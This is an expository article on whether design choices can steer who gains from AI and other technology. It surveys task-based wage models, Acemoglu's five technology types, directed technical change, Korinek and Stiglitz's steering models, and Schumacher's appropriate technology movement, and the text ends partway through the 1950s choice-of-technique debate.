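# Can technical design choices steer who gains from AI?

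## What a design choice can change about who gains

Technical design decisions determine what a machine, program or material does, what it costs to make, and what its user has to know. Engineers usually make these decisions with performance and cost in mind, but some have also designed for particular people, building pumps for poor villages, machine tools that leave the programming to skilled machinists, or AI models small enough to run on a cheap phone. Economists who study technology and wages can help explain when this can work and when other forces outweigh the design.

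The size of a technology's gains is the extra value that people get from the same labor and materials. The *distribution of gains* is a separate quantity, the split of that value among workers, owners, consumers, regions and countries. Suppose a new tool lets an electrician wire a house in half the time. The electrician may take on more jobs and earn more. If the tool is easy to master, novices may gain most, partly at the expense of people who spent years learning the trade. An employer may keep the saving as profit, or the tool's manufacturer may charge enough to capture it. Homeowners gain if competition pushes down the price of wiring. Whole places can lose, too. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, cite evidence that industrial robots cut the earnings of blue-collar specialists in the local labor markets that adopted the most robots.

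A common measure of the split is the *labor share*, the part of income or value added that goes to workers as pay. (Value added is the value of a firm's output minus the cost of the materials and services it bought.) Acemoglu and colleagues report that the labor share in US manufacturing fell from 74 percent in 1981 to 46 percent in 2016. For the broader economy, the latest official figure is a record low of 52.8 percent, in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that output per hour rose in the same quarter, so the total grew while the workers' share of it shrank. This doesn't necessarily mean lower pay, since a smaller share of a larger total can be more money.

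### Tasks, jobs and expertise

Most recent work on technology and pay treats a job as a bundle of *tasks*, units of work that a person or a machine can perform. An electrician plans circuits, pulls cable, strips wire, tests the result and fills in forms, and a machine may take over only one of these.

Each task requires some expertise, which earns high pay only when the task is needed and few people can do it. Acemoglu and colleagues compare school crossing guards, who earn around $40,000 a year in the United States, with air traffic controllers, who earn about $145,000. Both prevent collisions. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn the crossing guard's job in a few days, but a controller needs years of classes and apprenticeship. So a machine's effect on pay depends on which tasks it takes over as well as how many. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them typing.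 They resisted AI, and struck in 2023, because it threatened the part of their work that studios pay them for.

### Five types of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five types. Four of their examples come from electrical work and the fifth from medicine. They expect all five types to raise output per hour, so they judge the types only by how the gains are distributed.

| Type | What it does | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labor share | Good for workers? |
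|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Makes workers more effective at tasks they already do | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand stripper | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Makes a machine better, cheaper or faster at its present task | A lighter, faster electric stripper | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Automating | Moves a task from workers to a machine | A robot that installs cable | Down | Down | No |
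| New task-creating | Brings in work that calls for new expertise | Ethernet, fiber optics, lighting that senses occupancy | Up | Up | Yes, unambiguously |
| Expertise-leveling | Lets less expert workers do what used to take more expert ones | A device that reads blood oxygen through the skin | Up for entrants, often down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |

A better cable stripper can lower electricians' pay. Electricians who work faster can offer more wiring, which tends to lower its price, and if the price falls by more than output rises, each electrician earns less. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) derive this result formally in *Tasks at work* and use it to object to calling every technology that works alongside people "augmenting". A tool that speeds up existing tasks and a tool that creates new ones can push wages in opposite directions.

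Electricians lose more directly from the cable-installing robot. Cheaper installation may bring in far more orders, but the robot fills them. The electricians who used to do the work also lose the value of their expertise in it, whatever job they take next. Acemoglu and colleagues add that automation lowers costs, often benefits consumers, and can raise wages elsewhere in the economy. Their "no" applies to the workers whose expertise the machine replaces and to labor's share of income, not to society as a whole.

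Fiber optics and networked buildings had a different effect. People had to plan, install and maintain systems that no one had installed before, which took expertise that was scarce because it was new. Demand for labor rose, people had more kinds of tasks to do, and newcomers had no incumbents to undercut. Together, these effects are why only new tasks get an unqualified yes. Some US evidence supports this argument. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo compared 500 groups of workers between 1980 and 2016 and found that when a group lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by about 12 percent relative to other groups, while 10 percent more new tasks was associated with a relative rise of 8.5 percent.

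Still, the verdict "unambiguously good for workers" depends partly on how new work is defined. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, many of them in occupations with new names, such as warehouse picker. Acemoglu and colleagues count these as more work, not new work, because the jobs required little scarce expertise. New tasks also do not necessarily go to the people whom automation displaced. After 1980, machines took over many production and clerical tasks, while much of the new work appeared in professional, technical and managerial occupations that often require a degree. The verdict therefore applies to workers as a whole. The economist Joshua Gans doubts, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, that even the idea of a pro-worker technology is clear.

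Expertise-leveling tools affect different workers differently. A medical technician with a pulse oximeter can read a patient's blood oxygen in seconds. Before the device existed, one person drew blood, another analyzed it, and a doctor or nurse interpreted the result. The technician gains, and the others gain or lose depending on whether they have harder cases to turn to. App-based ride-hailing, which Acemoglu and colleagues also discuss, shows how large both the gains and the losses can be. Once phones could supply the route, almost anyone with a car could do a job that had required knowledge of the city, and many people did. Taxi drivers and chauffeurs earned 67 percent of the average American worker's income in 2000 and 55 percent in 2018, though the comparison does not separate lower pay for existing drivers from the arrival of lower-paid ones. Most technologies mix several of the five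 types, which is one reason a designer's label for a tool is weak evidence about its effects.

### One tool, two outcomes

The price effect is easiest to see in numbers. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, sets out a model of it for a single industry. If firms compete, the price of a product equals the wage divided by output per worker, and the number of jobs equals the quantity that customers buy divided by output per worker. In symbols, with *w* for the wage, *A* for output per worker and *D(p)* for the quantity that customers buy at price *p*:

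*p = w / A* and *L = D(p) / A*

How employment *L* changes when *A* rises depends on the *elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent.

If a tool doubles the output of 100 electricians who each wire one house a week, and their wage stays constant, the price of wiring a house halves. With a demand elasticity of 0.5 at every price, customers then buy 2^0.5 times as much wiring, or about 141 houses a week. That takes 71 electricians, so 29 lose their jobs. With an elasticity of 2, customers buy four times as much, or 400 houses a week, and the same tool raises employment to 200 electricians. In general, employment changes by a factor of 2^(elasticity − 1), so it stays the same when the elasticity is exactly 1.

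Holding the wage constant is a simplification that puts the whole adjustment on jobs. If all 100 electricians instead stay in the trade, perhaps because they have no good alternative, they now wire 200 houses a week, and the price has to fall until customers want that many. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price drops to a quarter of its old level, so an electrician doing twice the work earns half as much. With an elasticity of 2, the price drops only to about 71 percent of its old level, and earnings rise by about 41 percent. In real trades, some people leave and the rest accept a different wage.

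Bessen's historical evidence suggests that the elasticity of demand also changes as a market matures. In the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so employment grew. People who had owned very little clothing bought more, then found other uses for cheap cloth. By the middle of the twentieth century most of those wants were met, and further price cuts raised sales only slightly. The industry's production workforce fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Imports account for some of that loss, particularly after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of it to technology and changing demand. An engineer who wanted to protect weavers' jobs would have needed to know whether lower prices would still raise sales enough to offset the labor saved.

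### From a design to an income

Demand is only one of the things that determine how a design choice affects pay. The process can be divided into five stages: the design, the price and supply of the finished product, the decision to buy it, its use in the workplace, and the adjustment of wages and prices that follows.

A product's design determines which tasks it can perform, what its user must know, and which complementary inputs it needs, such as electricity, repair or data. Designers make these choices, but they work for firms and funders with their own interests, which are the subject of the theory of directed technical change.

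Price and supply then determine how the gains are divided between the seller and the buyers. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. They estimated the users' *consumer surplus*, the value of the tools to users beyond what they pay, at $172 billion a year. Consumer revenue from chatbots worldwide was around $14.2 billion. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker, *What is generative AI worth?*, which repeats the survey, put the surplus at $183 billion by July 2026. The gains were uneven among users: in March 2026 the average user wanted $124.50 to go without for a month, and the median user only about $11. These estimates rest on answers to a hypothetical question, and they count people only as users, so a translator who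 likes her chatbot but has lost clients to it is counted as a gainer. The split also doesn't follow from how a chatbot works, since the same program at ten times the price would leave users with less.

At work, the employer usually buys the technology, and the worker who uses it may have no say. Their interests diverge most where workers earn *rents*, income above what they would need to stay in their present job. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and could earn $20 elsewhere, and a machine does the same work for $25. The firm saves $5 an hour by buying the machine, and the worker loses $10. The economy as a whole is $5 worse off, because a $25 machine has freed a person whose time is worth $20 in other work. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024) find that firms do aim automation at tasks where workers earn rents. Using American data from 1980 to 2016, they estimate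 that this waste offset 60 to 90 percent of automation's productivity gains. The estimate comes from a model of the whole economy, not a direct count, and the range is wide. If it is even roughly right, the size of the gains and their distribution are linked, because a buyer who wants a larger share may choose a technology that reduces the total.

After an employer buys a tool, managers decide what to use it for. Acemoglu and colleagues compare Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant that coaches custodial workers through their cleaning jobs, with Flex, the phone app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They guess that the two use similar technology, though Empowerment Companion is meant to support workers' own judgment and Flex is apparently meant to enforce central control. They say they cannot tell whether employers will find it more profitable to use the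 first like the second. Employers also affect whether workers use a tool at all. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in late 2024. Where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40 percent had used one at work. Where the employer encouraged use, supplied a company chatbot and offered training, 93 percent had, and 19 percent reported saving more than an hour a day. Employers who invest in chatbots may differ in other ways, so this support may not explain the whole gap.

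Wages and prices are the last to change, which can take years. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to official pay records and found that chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT appeared, even for daily users. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out an average change of more than 2 percent. Most users (85 percent) spent the time they saved on other tasks in the same job. Among workers who had adopted chatbots and then changed occupation, earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than among other employed people, but there were too few of these workers to move the average. The records end in December 2024, so they cover early chatbots and only the beginning of any adjustment.

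A designer controls the first of these stages, sometimes helps set the price, and can influence the rest only by making some uses easier than others. How much difference this makes is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between a village pump and an AI model. For each case, we need to find out which stage determined how the gains were distributed, and how much the designer could influence that stage.

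## Directed technical change: what sets the direction of innovation

Most engineers work for a company or funder that expects a return on their designs, and that return depends on prices and markets the engineers do not set. *Directed technical change* is the theory that prices, market size and policy determine which inputs new technology favors. An input is anything a firm uses in production, such as skilled labor, unskilled labor, machines or fuel. Economists have used the theory to explain why new machines replaced craftsmen in some periods, while new tools made graduates more valuable in others. The theory also helps in judging how much one well-meaning designer can do while other inventors follow profit.

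### Early versions of the theory

The British economist John Hicks first formulated the idea in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). He argued that when one input becomes more expensive relative to the others, people have a reason to invent ways of using less of it. High wages should therefore lead to labor-saving machines. Hicks did not explain how inventors or firms choose among possible inventions.

In 1964, Charles Kennedy argued that a firm can look for improvements that make labor more productive or improvements that make capital more productive, but faster progress on one means slower progress on the other (as explained in Acemoglu 2001, *Factor Prices and Technical Change*). A firm that wants to cut costs as fast as possible therefore tends to focus on improving the input that makes up more of its costs. If wages are two-thirds of costs and capital is the other third, a 1 percent saving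 in labor cuts total costs by about 0.67 percent, while a 1 percent saving in capital cuts them by only 0.33 percent.

Other economists of the 1960s, including Paul Samuelson, Emmanuel Drandakis and Edmund Phelps, built this trade-off into models of economic growth. In the model of Drandakis and Phelps, labor's share of income settles at a constant level. Saving can increase the stock of capital, but the workforce is fixed in the model, so only better technology can increase the effective supply of labor. In the long run, all innovation therefore goes into raising the productivity of labor. The long fall in the American labor share is hard to reconcile with the model's constant share.

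In these models, nobody earns anything by inventing. Firms pick improvements from a menu for free, and they aim for the fastest cut in costs rather than the highest profit. Economists took this shortcut because any number of firms can use a better method once someone has found it, so an economy that doubles its labor and capital and also improves its methods more than doubles its output. The standard model of perfect competition has no solution in that case. Around 1990, Paul Romer and others solved the problem by assuming that inventors have a monopoly on their inventions, which lets them recover the cost of research. Daron Acemoglu then used this approach to study which inventions people would make. He published a version about skilled labor in 1998 and a general one in *Directed Technical Change* (2002).

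### The price effect and the market-size effect

The general model has two inputs, Z and L. Z can stand for college-educated workers and L for everyone else. Each group makes its own kind of goods with its own kind of machines, and an inventor who develops a new machine rents it to the firms that employ that group. The profit from a new machine for Z, relative to the profit from a new machine for L, is:

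*π_Z / π_L = (p_Z / p_L)^(1/β) × (Z / L)*

Here *p_Z* and *p_L* are the prices of the goods the two groups make, and *β* is the share of those goods' value that goes to the workers.

The price term produces the *price effect*. A machine earns more if it helps make expensive goods, and goods made by scarce workers tend to be expensive, so inventors have a reason to serve the scarce input. This is close to Hicks's idea. The term *Z / L* produces the *market-size effect*. A machine for skilled workers earns more if there are more skilled workers to use it, so inventors have a reason to serve the plentiful input. The two effects work against each other, because when there are more skilled workers, they make more goods and the price of those goods falls.

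Which effect is stronger depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other as their relative price changes. If σ is 2, a 1 percent fall in the relative wage of skilled workers leads firms to employ about 2 percent more of them relative to unskilled workers. Economists call two inputs *gross substitutes* if σ is above 1 and *gross complements* if it is below 1. In the basic version of the model, with *N* for the number of machine types and *w* for the wage, the long-run results are:

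*N_Z / N_L* moves with *(Z / L)^(σ − 1)*

*w_Z / w_L* moves with *(Z / L)^(σ − 2)*

Suppose the number of skilled workers doubles relative to the number of unskilled workers, and σ is 2.5. The relative size of the market for skilled workers' machines also doubles. Skilled workers' goods become more plentiful and cheaper, and the price term in the profit formula falls to about 0.76 of its old value (2^(−1/σ) = 2^(−0.4)). Before any new machines are invented, relative wages follow the price term, so the skilled wage falls about 24 percent relative to the unskilled wage. But a new machine for skilled workers becomes about 1.5 times as profitable as before (2 × 0.76), relative to a machine for unskilled workers.

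Inventors therefore turn to machines for skilled workers. Each new machine lets skilled workers produce more, which lowers the price of their goods further. The shift ends when the price term has fallen to one-half, offsetting the doubled market. By then the number of skilled machine types, relative to unskilled ones, has risen by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. A group's wage is proportional to its number of machine types multiplied by its price term, so the relative skilled wage ends at 2.8 × 0.5, or about 1.41 times its starting level, even though skilled workers are twice as common as before.

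With σ at 1.5, firms find it harder to substitute skilled workers for unskilled ones, and the relative wage of skilled workers first falls about 37 percent. A new machine for skilled workers becomes only 1.26 times as profitable as before. Inventors still shift toward machines for skilled workers, but the relative number of machine types rises by a factor of just 1.41. The relative wage ends at 1.41 × 0.5 of its starting level, a fall of about 29 percent.

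| σ | Relative wage of Z at first | Relative number of machine types for Z, long run | Relative wage of Z, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 24% lower | 2.83 times as many | 41% higher |
| 1.5 | 37% lower | 1.41 times as many | 29% lower |
| 0.5 | 75% lower | 0.71 times as many | 65% lower |

In the last row, the inputs are complements, so the price effect is stronger and inventors turn to machines for L, which has become scarce. The relative wage of Z still recovers slightly, because better-equipped L workers need more Z alongside them. In all three rows, the new technology raises the relative pay of the input that became more plentiful, compared with what it would have been without invention. This gain outweighs the initial fall in pay only when σ is above 2.

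These figures assume that past inventions make later research easier to the same degree for both inputs. Acemoglu also allows for *path dependence*, in which research on machines for skilled workers builds mainly on earlier machines for skilled workers. He measures it with δ, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and finds that an input's long-run relative wage rises when it becomes more plentiful if σ exceeds 2 − δ. With σ at 1.5 and δ at 0.5, the relative wage returns to its starting point instead of staying 29 percent below it. A forecast of who gains from a larger skilled workforce therefore depends on both σ and δ. Acemoglu thought patent citations pointed to at least some path dependence, but that the data could not show how much.

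Acemoglu (1998), in *Why Do New Technologies Complement Skills?*, used a version of the model to try to explain changes in American wages. In the 1970s, the share of college graduates in the workforce grew rapidly, and the college premium, the extra pay that graduates earn, fell. In the 1980s the premium rose sharply, although the share of graduates was still growing. Acemoglu suggested that the growing number of graduates may have caused both changes. In this account, the premium fell at first because more graduates were competing for the same jobs, then rose because inventors responded to the larger market with technology that graduates could use.

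The theory can also explain the opposite case, in which technology replaces skilled workers. Weaving machines and the factory system replaced skilled craftsmen in the early nineteenth century, when, Acemoglu notes, unskilled workers were crowding into British cities. A theory in which new technology always requires more skill cannot easily explain those machines. But a theory that fits two periods after the fact can still be wrong, since much else changed in both. A better test needs a change in the supply or price of an input that inventors did not cause.

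### Evidence from cotton and from machinery patents

The American Civil War caused one such change. It cut off much of the Southern cotton that British textile mills relied on, and producers had to shift to lower-quality Indian cotton. Hanlon (2015), in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, treated the two kinds of cotton as the two inputs of the model. The war was unrelated to the state of British textile engineering, so any later change in invention was probably a response to the change in supply.

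Hanlon tested two predictions. If the inputs are close enough substitutes, inventors should improve the use of whichever has become relatively abundant, in this case Indian cotton. If this response is strong enough, its relative price should then rise even though it is more plentiful, as skilled wages do in the example with σ at 2.5. Hanlon found that British inventors did develop technologies that made better use of Indian cotton, and that its relative price rebounded.

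Hicks's version of the idea predicts that inventors would instead have looked for ways to use the scarce American cotton more efficiently. The result is therefore good evidence for the market-size effect, at least for two materials that the same mills could spin. It is weaker evidence about workers, who cannot replace one another as easily as the two kinds of cotton can. The gains from a higher price for Indian cotton may have gone to growers, merchants or shippers, so the direction of invention alone does not show who gained.

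In *Induced Automation Innovation*, Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2025) asked whether higher wages lead machinery makers to invent more automation. To test this, they first separated automation patents from other machinery patents. They checked this classification by comparing American industries, and found that those with a higher share of automation in their machinery saw larger declines in routine tasks.

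They then needed wage changes that differed from one inventing company to another. A company that develops packing machines cares mostly about the wages its customers pay, and those customers are spread over several countries. Two machine makers with laboratories in the same town therefore face different incentives if they sell mainly in different countries. The researchers combined wage data from 41 countries with each company's exposure to those markets, and estimated how its patenting responded to the low-skill and high-skill wages its customers paid.

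Hémous and colleagues found that a 1 percent rise in low-skill wages increases automation patents by 2 to 5 percent but does not affect other machinery patents. A general boom in a company's markets would probably have raised both kinds of patent, so it is unlikely to explain the result. A press release on the study, carried by the German science news service idw, gives energy efficiency as an example of innovation that wage changes did not affect. It also names minimum wage increases and Germany's Hartz labor market reforms of the 2000s as policies that shape the incentive to automate.

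A policy that raises low pay can therefore induce automation. A higher minimum wage helps the people who keep their jobs, but it also makes machines that could do those jobs more valuable to develop. The result does not show that low-paid workers lose on balance, because the study measures invention rather than employment, and companies patent many machines that few customers buy. Still, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that firms aim automation at workers who earn rents, and something similar seems to happen earlier, when the machines are invented. The way a government raises low pay may therefore matter. A minimum wage raises what the worker costs the employer, whereas a subsidy or payroll tax cut can raise take-home pay without making a replacement machine more attractive.

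Wages are not the only prices that affect invention. Economists have looked for similar responses in clean-car patents after fuel prices rose, and in farm machinery after the United States ended the Bracero program, which had brought in Mexican farm workers. It is also unclear whether low-skill wages will matter most in future. Hémous and colleagues call for research on whether rising high-skill pay now draws inventors toward newer automation technologies such as AI.

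### Steering technology on purpose

If prices influence the direction of invention, a government could try to steer it by changing prices. In *Steering Technological Progress*, an early, partly unfinished draft, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2020) work out when it should. They imagine a planner who cares about how income is distributed but cannot transfer it between people and can only choose the technology. Competitive firms choose the technology that yields the most output from the available labor and capital. The planner may choose differently, because technology also affects what each input earns.

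Their first step is to split the effect of any new technology into two parts. The scale part raises or lowers everyone's income by the same percentage as total output. The redistributive part is whatever remains, and it always sums to zero. For any input:

*change in pay = redistribution + pay × (change in output / output)*

Suppose an economy produces $100, of which workers receive $60 and owners of capital $40. A new machine raises output to $110, with $62 going to workers and $48 to owners. If the shares had stayed the same, workers would have received $66 and owners $44. The scale part is therefore a gain of $6 for workers and $4 for owners, and the redistributive part moves $4 from workers to owners. Workers gain $2 overall, and a planner has to weigh that against what a different machine might have given them.

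A tax or subsidy can make firms choose the technology the planner would choose. Suppose an extra dollar is worth twice as much to a worker as to an owner, because workers are poorer. One machine cuts wages by $4 and raises owners' income by $7. Competitive firms adopt it because it adds $3 to output, but the planner counts a loss of 8 against a gain of 7 and wants to stop it. A tax of slightly more than $3 will do that. Another tool raises wages by $3 and cuts owners' income by $4. Firms reject it because it reduces output by $1, but the planner counts a gain of 6 against a loss of 4 and wants firms to adopt it. A subsidy of slightly more than $1 will make them do so.

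The general formula, in the form that Korinek and Stiglitz (2025) give, is:

*τ = −F_ℓA · Cov(u′, ℓ)*

The tax on a technology is *τ*, and a negative tax is a subsidy. *F_ℓA* is the technology's effect on the pay of each input. *Cov(u′, ℓ)* is the covariance between the value of an extra dollar to a person, *u′*, and the amount of that input the person owns, *ℓ*. It is positive for an input that mostly poor people supply. The planner therefore subsidizes technology that raises the pay of such inputs and taxes technology that lowers it. To use the formula, a government would have to know how a technology will affect pay before it has spread, and Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge this difficulty. They offer the formulas as a guide to the right direction, and suggest that governments could promise to set the measures once the effects are visible.

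### Better machines or better-equipped workers

Counterintuitively, a planner in the model who favors workers may prefer technology that makes machines more productive to technology that makes workers more productive. This depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. Korinek and Stiglitz consider a σ below 1 more plausible, which means capital and labor are gross complements.

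Suppose σ is 0.5 and workers and owners of capital each earn $50 at the start. In the formula, an invention that doubles the productivity of machines raises output by a third, but wages rise to about $89 while owners' income falls to about $44. If the invention doubles the productivity of labor instead, output rises by the same amount, but wages fall to about $44 and owners receive about $89. The other input gains in each case because the two have to work together, so improving one makes the other the bottleneck and raises its income.

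Suppose owners receive 40 percent of income and σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is 0.6. A 1 percent improvement in labor productivity then raises wages by about 0.33 percent and the return on capital by 1 percent, so workers and owners both gain. A 1 percent improvement in machines raises wages by about 0.67 percent and leaves the return on capital unchanged. At that income share, improving machines raises wages more than improving labor productivity does as long as σ is below 0.8. Between 0.8 and 1, better machines still raise wages relative to the return on capital, but wages themselves rise more when labor productivity improves. The model holds the amounts of labor and capital fixed. Over time, a higher return on capital should lead people to invest more, and the extra machines would raise wages further.

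The result is awkward for designers who say their tools help workers. Korinek and Stiglitz give intelligent assistants as an example of labor-friendly technology, but also classify them as labor-augmenting. They reconcile the two by saying that the benefit to workers depends on the elasticity, as it did for the electricians, and they think drivers lost out in this way with ride-sharing apps.

Automation differs from better machines for existing tasks, and the planner wants less of it than competitive firms choose. In their model of automation, the share of tasks that machines perform equals the share of income that goes to capital. Suppose firms automate 40 percent of tasks, which maximizes output at $100 and gives workers $60. If the planner holds automation to 35 percent, output falls by only about $0.50 and wages rise to nearly $65. At 30 percent, output is about $2.10 below its maximum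 and wages are $68.50. The first reductions in automation lose little output because firms automate until the last task saves them almost nothing, and each further reduction loses more. The planner can reach the same lower share of automated tasks by encouraging the invention of new tasks for people, the kind of technology Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson rate best for workers.

### Technology that weakens workers' bargaining power

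The model so far assumes no conflict between the firm and its workers. The firm chooses the most productive technology and pays the market wage. Korinek and Stiglitz drop this assumption in a second model, where the firm also chooses how specialized each job is. Specialized jobs are more productive, but workers can ask for higher pay when few others can do their job.

A hypothetical firm can choose between a process that needs specialists and produces $105 an hour per worker, and a standardized one that anyone can learn and that produces $100. If specialists can bargain for $30 an hour and the other workers for $20, the firm keeps $75 from the first process and $80 from the second. It chooses the second, although it produces $5 less. A planner who puts enough weight on workers would choose the first. Korinek and Stiglitz cite the conveyor belt and the standard procedures of fast-food kitchens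 as possible examples of technology that appeals to firms partly because it reduces workers' bargaining power.

In both cases, the design may also have raised output a great deal, and a historian would need to separate the two motives. Still, the model gives a reason to doubt that a design is efficient just because firms adopted it. This problem resembles the rent problem in the previous section, except that the firm does not need a machine that can do the work, because it can keep its workers and change their jobs.

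### When redistribution does better

The planner in the 2020 model could redistribute only through technology, because the model had no direct transfers. Real governments have income taxes and benefits, but these are costly to run and change people's behavior. Korinek and Stiglitz (2025) therefore added transfers that waste part of the money they move. If transfers waste nothing, the planner should let firms maximize output and then share it out. The more transfers waste, the stronger the case for raising workers' pay by choosing different technology.

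The case for steering also changes as technology makes labor less valuable. At first it grows stronger, because wages fall and workers need larger transfers. Larger transfers waste more, so each dollar that reaches workers through wages becomes more useful. Past a critical threshold, the case weakens because there is less labor income for steering to raise. A technology that raises wages by 10 percent adds $4,000 to an income of $40,000, but only $400 to an income of $4,000. Eventually the planner does better to accept the more productive technology and redistribute more. The model implies that this threshold exists, but not when or at what wage it occurs.

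The main results have stayed the same across versions. The May 2025 version keeps the split into two parts, the tax formula, the result on capital-augmenting technology and the model of workers' bargaining power. It adds a model of robots that can do everything a worker can, in which no employer pays a worker more than a robot costs, and a tax on robots raises that limit. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) still list robot taxes, factor-augmenting progress and automation as applications in the abstract of the latest version, and they restate the threshold and the importance of weak safety nets. They also say that as labor loses economic value, steering should focus on human well-being rather than labor productivity. The abstract does not mention the bargaining-power result, so the support for that result comes from the earlier versions.

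Costinot and Werning (2018), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, are less enthusiastic about steering. In their model, the government can tax income at rates that vary with earnings and can also tax the firms that produce robots. Using Acemoglu and Restrepo's evidence on how robots affected American wages, they calculate an efficient robot tax of 1 to 3.7 percent. In a simple example, they also show that the best tax can fall as robots become cheaper, even though inequality rises and the government cares only about the worst-off. Finally, they find that concern for low-paid workers gives no additional reason to tax or subsidize innovation if the government can tax the use of the new technology.

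Much of the disagreement comes from which tools the government has in each model. A planner who can tax incomes well has little need to interfere with invention. But both papers find that steering can lose importance as machines improve. In *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation* (Institute for New Economic Thinking), Korinek treats steering as a way to give governments time to build other ways of sharing income, such as a basic income that grows with non-labor income.

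### What one engineer can change

Korinek and Stiglitz put some hope in inventors. They think inventors are perhaps the best judges of what their inventions will do, and that many would like to help the average worker but treat the effect on jobs as an afterthought. However, an engineer chooses for one project, not for the whole economy as their planner does.

Refusing to build something has little effect in these models. If an engineer declines to develop a machine that would replace warehouse packers, the machine remains as profitable as before, so another company has the same reason to develop it. In Acemoglu's model, the long-run balance between the two kinds of machine depends on the supply of each input, on σ and on the cost of research, not on the motives of one inventor. A refusal could have more effect if the engineer owns a patent on the machine and does not license it, but patents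 expire and rivals can often find another method. The response that Hémous and colleagues measured suggests that many companies are ready to step in when the reward rises.

An engineer has more freedom where two designs are almost equally profitable. In the automation example, lowering automation from 40 to 35 percent reduced output by only half a percent, which a company with some slack can absorb. But workers gained in that example because the whole economy automated less. A single company that automates less hires a few more people at the going wage, and its effect on pay across the labor market is too small to notice. A tax or a labor agreement that binds every company can raise pay by reducing automation across the economy.

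Some benefits stay with the people who use the tool. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that work gives people autonomy, meaning, status and company as well as income. In their model, competitive firms ignore these nonmonetary benefits when they choose technology because wages do not reflect them. For example, two versions of a scheduling program may cost the same to build and save the employer the same money, but only one lets workers swap shifts. An engineer who chooses that version directly improves its users' jobs, unless the employer switches the feature off.

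Timing also matters if research is path-dependent, because the first few inventions in a new line make the next ones cheaper to develop, for rivals as well as for the inventor. An engineer can therefore change which projects other people find profitable by showing that a neglected kind of tool works, but not by joining or leaving a crowded field. In Acemoglu's model, however, inventors earn nothing from helping their successors, so a company that follows profit will start too few new lines. The first steps may depend on public money or on people with some other motive.

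## The appropriate technology movement, 1965–1985

The appropriate technology movement tried to start a new line of technology without waiting for companies to find it profitable. *Appropriate technology* is technology chosen to fit the labor, capital, skills and needs of the place where it is used. From the mid-1960s, volunteers, engineers and aid workers looked for cheap, simple equipment for places with many workers and little money. In the 1970s the idea spread to rich countries and attracted environmentalists. By the mid-1980s most of the enthusiasm had faded.

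### Schumacher's cost per workplace

The movement's founder, the German-born British economist E. F. Schumacher, spent 20 years at the National Coal Board, which ran Britain's nationalized mines. Leonard (2022), in *Between the 'Hand-Loom' and the 'Samson Stripper'*, describes how Schumacher helped to close pits and mechanize the rest at work, while in his own time he argued for simple tools and village workshops in Asia. He had reviewed Burma's development plan for the United Nations in 1955 and advised India's Planning Commission in 1962. He came to think that both countries were trying to go straight from traditional tools to the most advanced technology.

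In *Small is Beautiful*, Schumacher (1973) measured the level of a technology by the cost of the equipment each worker needs. He gave the traditional tools of a poor country a symbolic value of £1 and the modern machinery of a rich country a value of £1,000. He thought £1,000 technology was destroying village jobs much faster than it created factory jobs. He proposed an *intermediate technology* of about £100, which would produce far more than traditional tools and cost far less than modern machinery.

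The cost of a workplace also affects who can own one. Schumacher estimated that a workplace in a rich country cost about one year of a worker's income, so someone who saved a month's earnings every year could buy one after 12 years. If a workplace cost ten years' income, the same person would need 120 years. Expensive machines therefore could not spread from one villager to the next, and Schumacher believed that seeing them led people to give up work they already did. He wanted new workplaces to be close to where people lived, cheap enough to create in large numbers, and simple to run and repair. He also wanted them to make goods for local people, mainly from local materials.

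In a 1971 talk he applied this reasoning to India. The Schumacher Center for New Economics' *Unemployment and Productivity (Guide to Chapter 14)* quotes his figures. He took India's national income to be £15,000 million a year and assumed that 5 percent of it could go into creating jobs. Over ten years that comes to £7,500 million, and the number of jobs it could create depends on the cost of each.

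| Cost per workplace | New workplaces a year |
|---|---|
| £150 | 5 million |
| £1,500 | 500,000 |
| £5,000 | 150,000 |

(Schumacher gave the last figure as about 170,000, but his own numbers work out at 150,000.) He left out growth in national income because he expected population growth to cancel it. The table also leaves out what each workplace produces. A £5,000 workplace has to produce 33 times as much as a £150 one to yield the same output per pound. If it produces more than that, a country that chooses the cheaper workplaces gains jobs but loses output, and many economists thought this was usually the case.

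### The economists' debate on choice of technique

Economists had been arguing about the choice of technique in poor countries since the 1950s. Richard Eckaus's *The Factor-Proportions Problem in Underdeveloped Areas* (1955) explained how a country could have modern industry and mass unemployment at the same time. In some industries, extra workers add little output without extra equipment; ten more people in a power station, for example, add almost no electricity. The elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in these industries is close to zero. If such industries take most of the investment, the country runs out of capital before everyone has a job.

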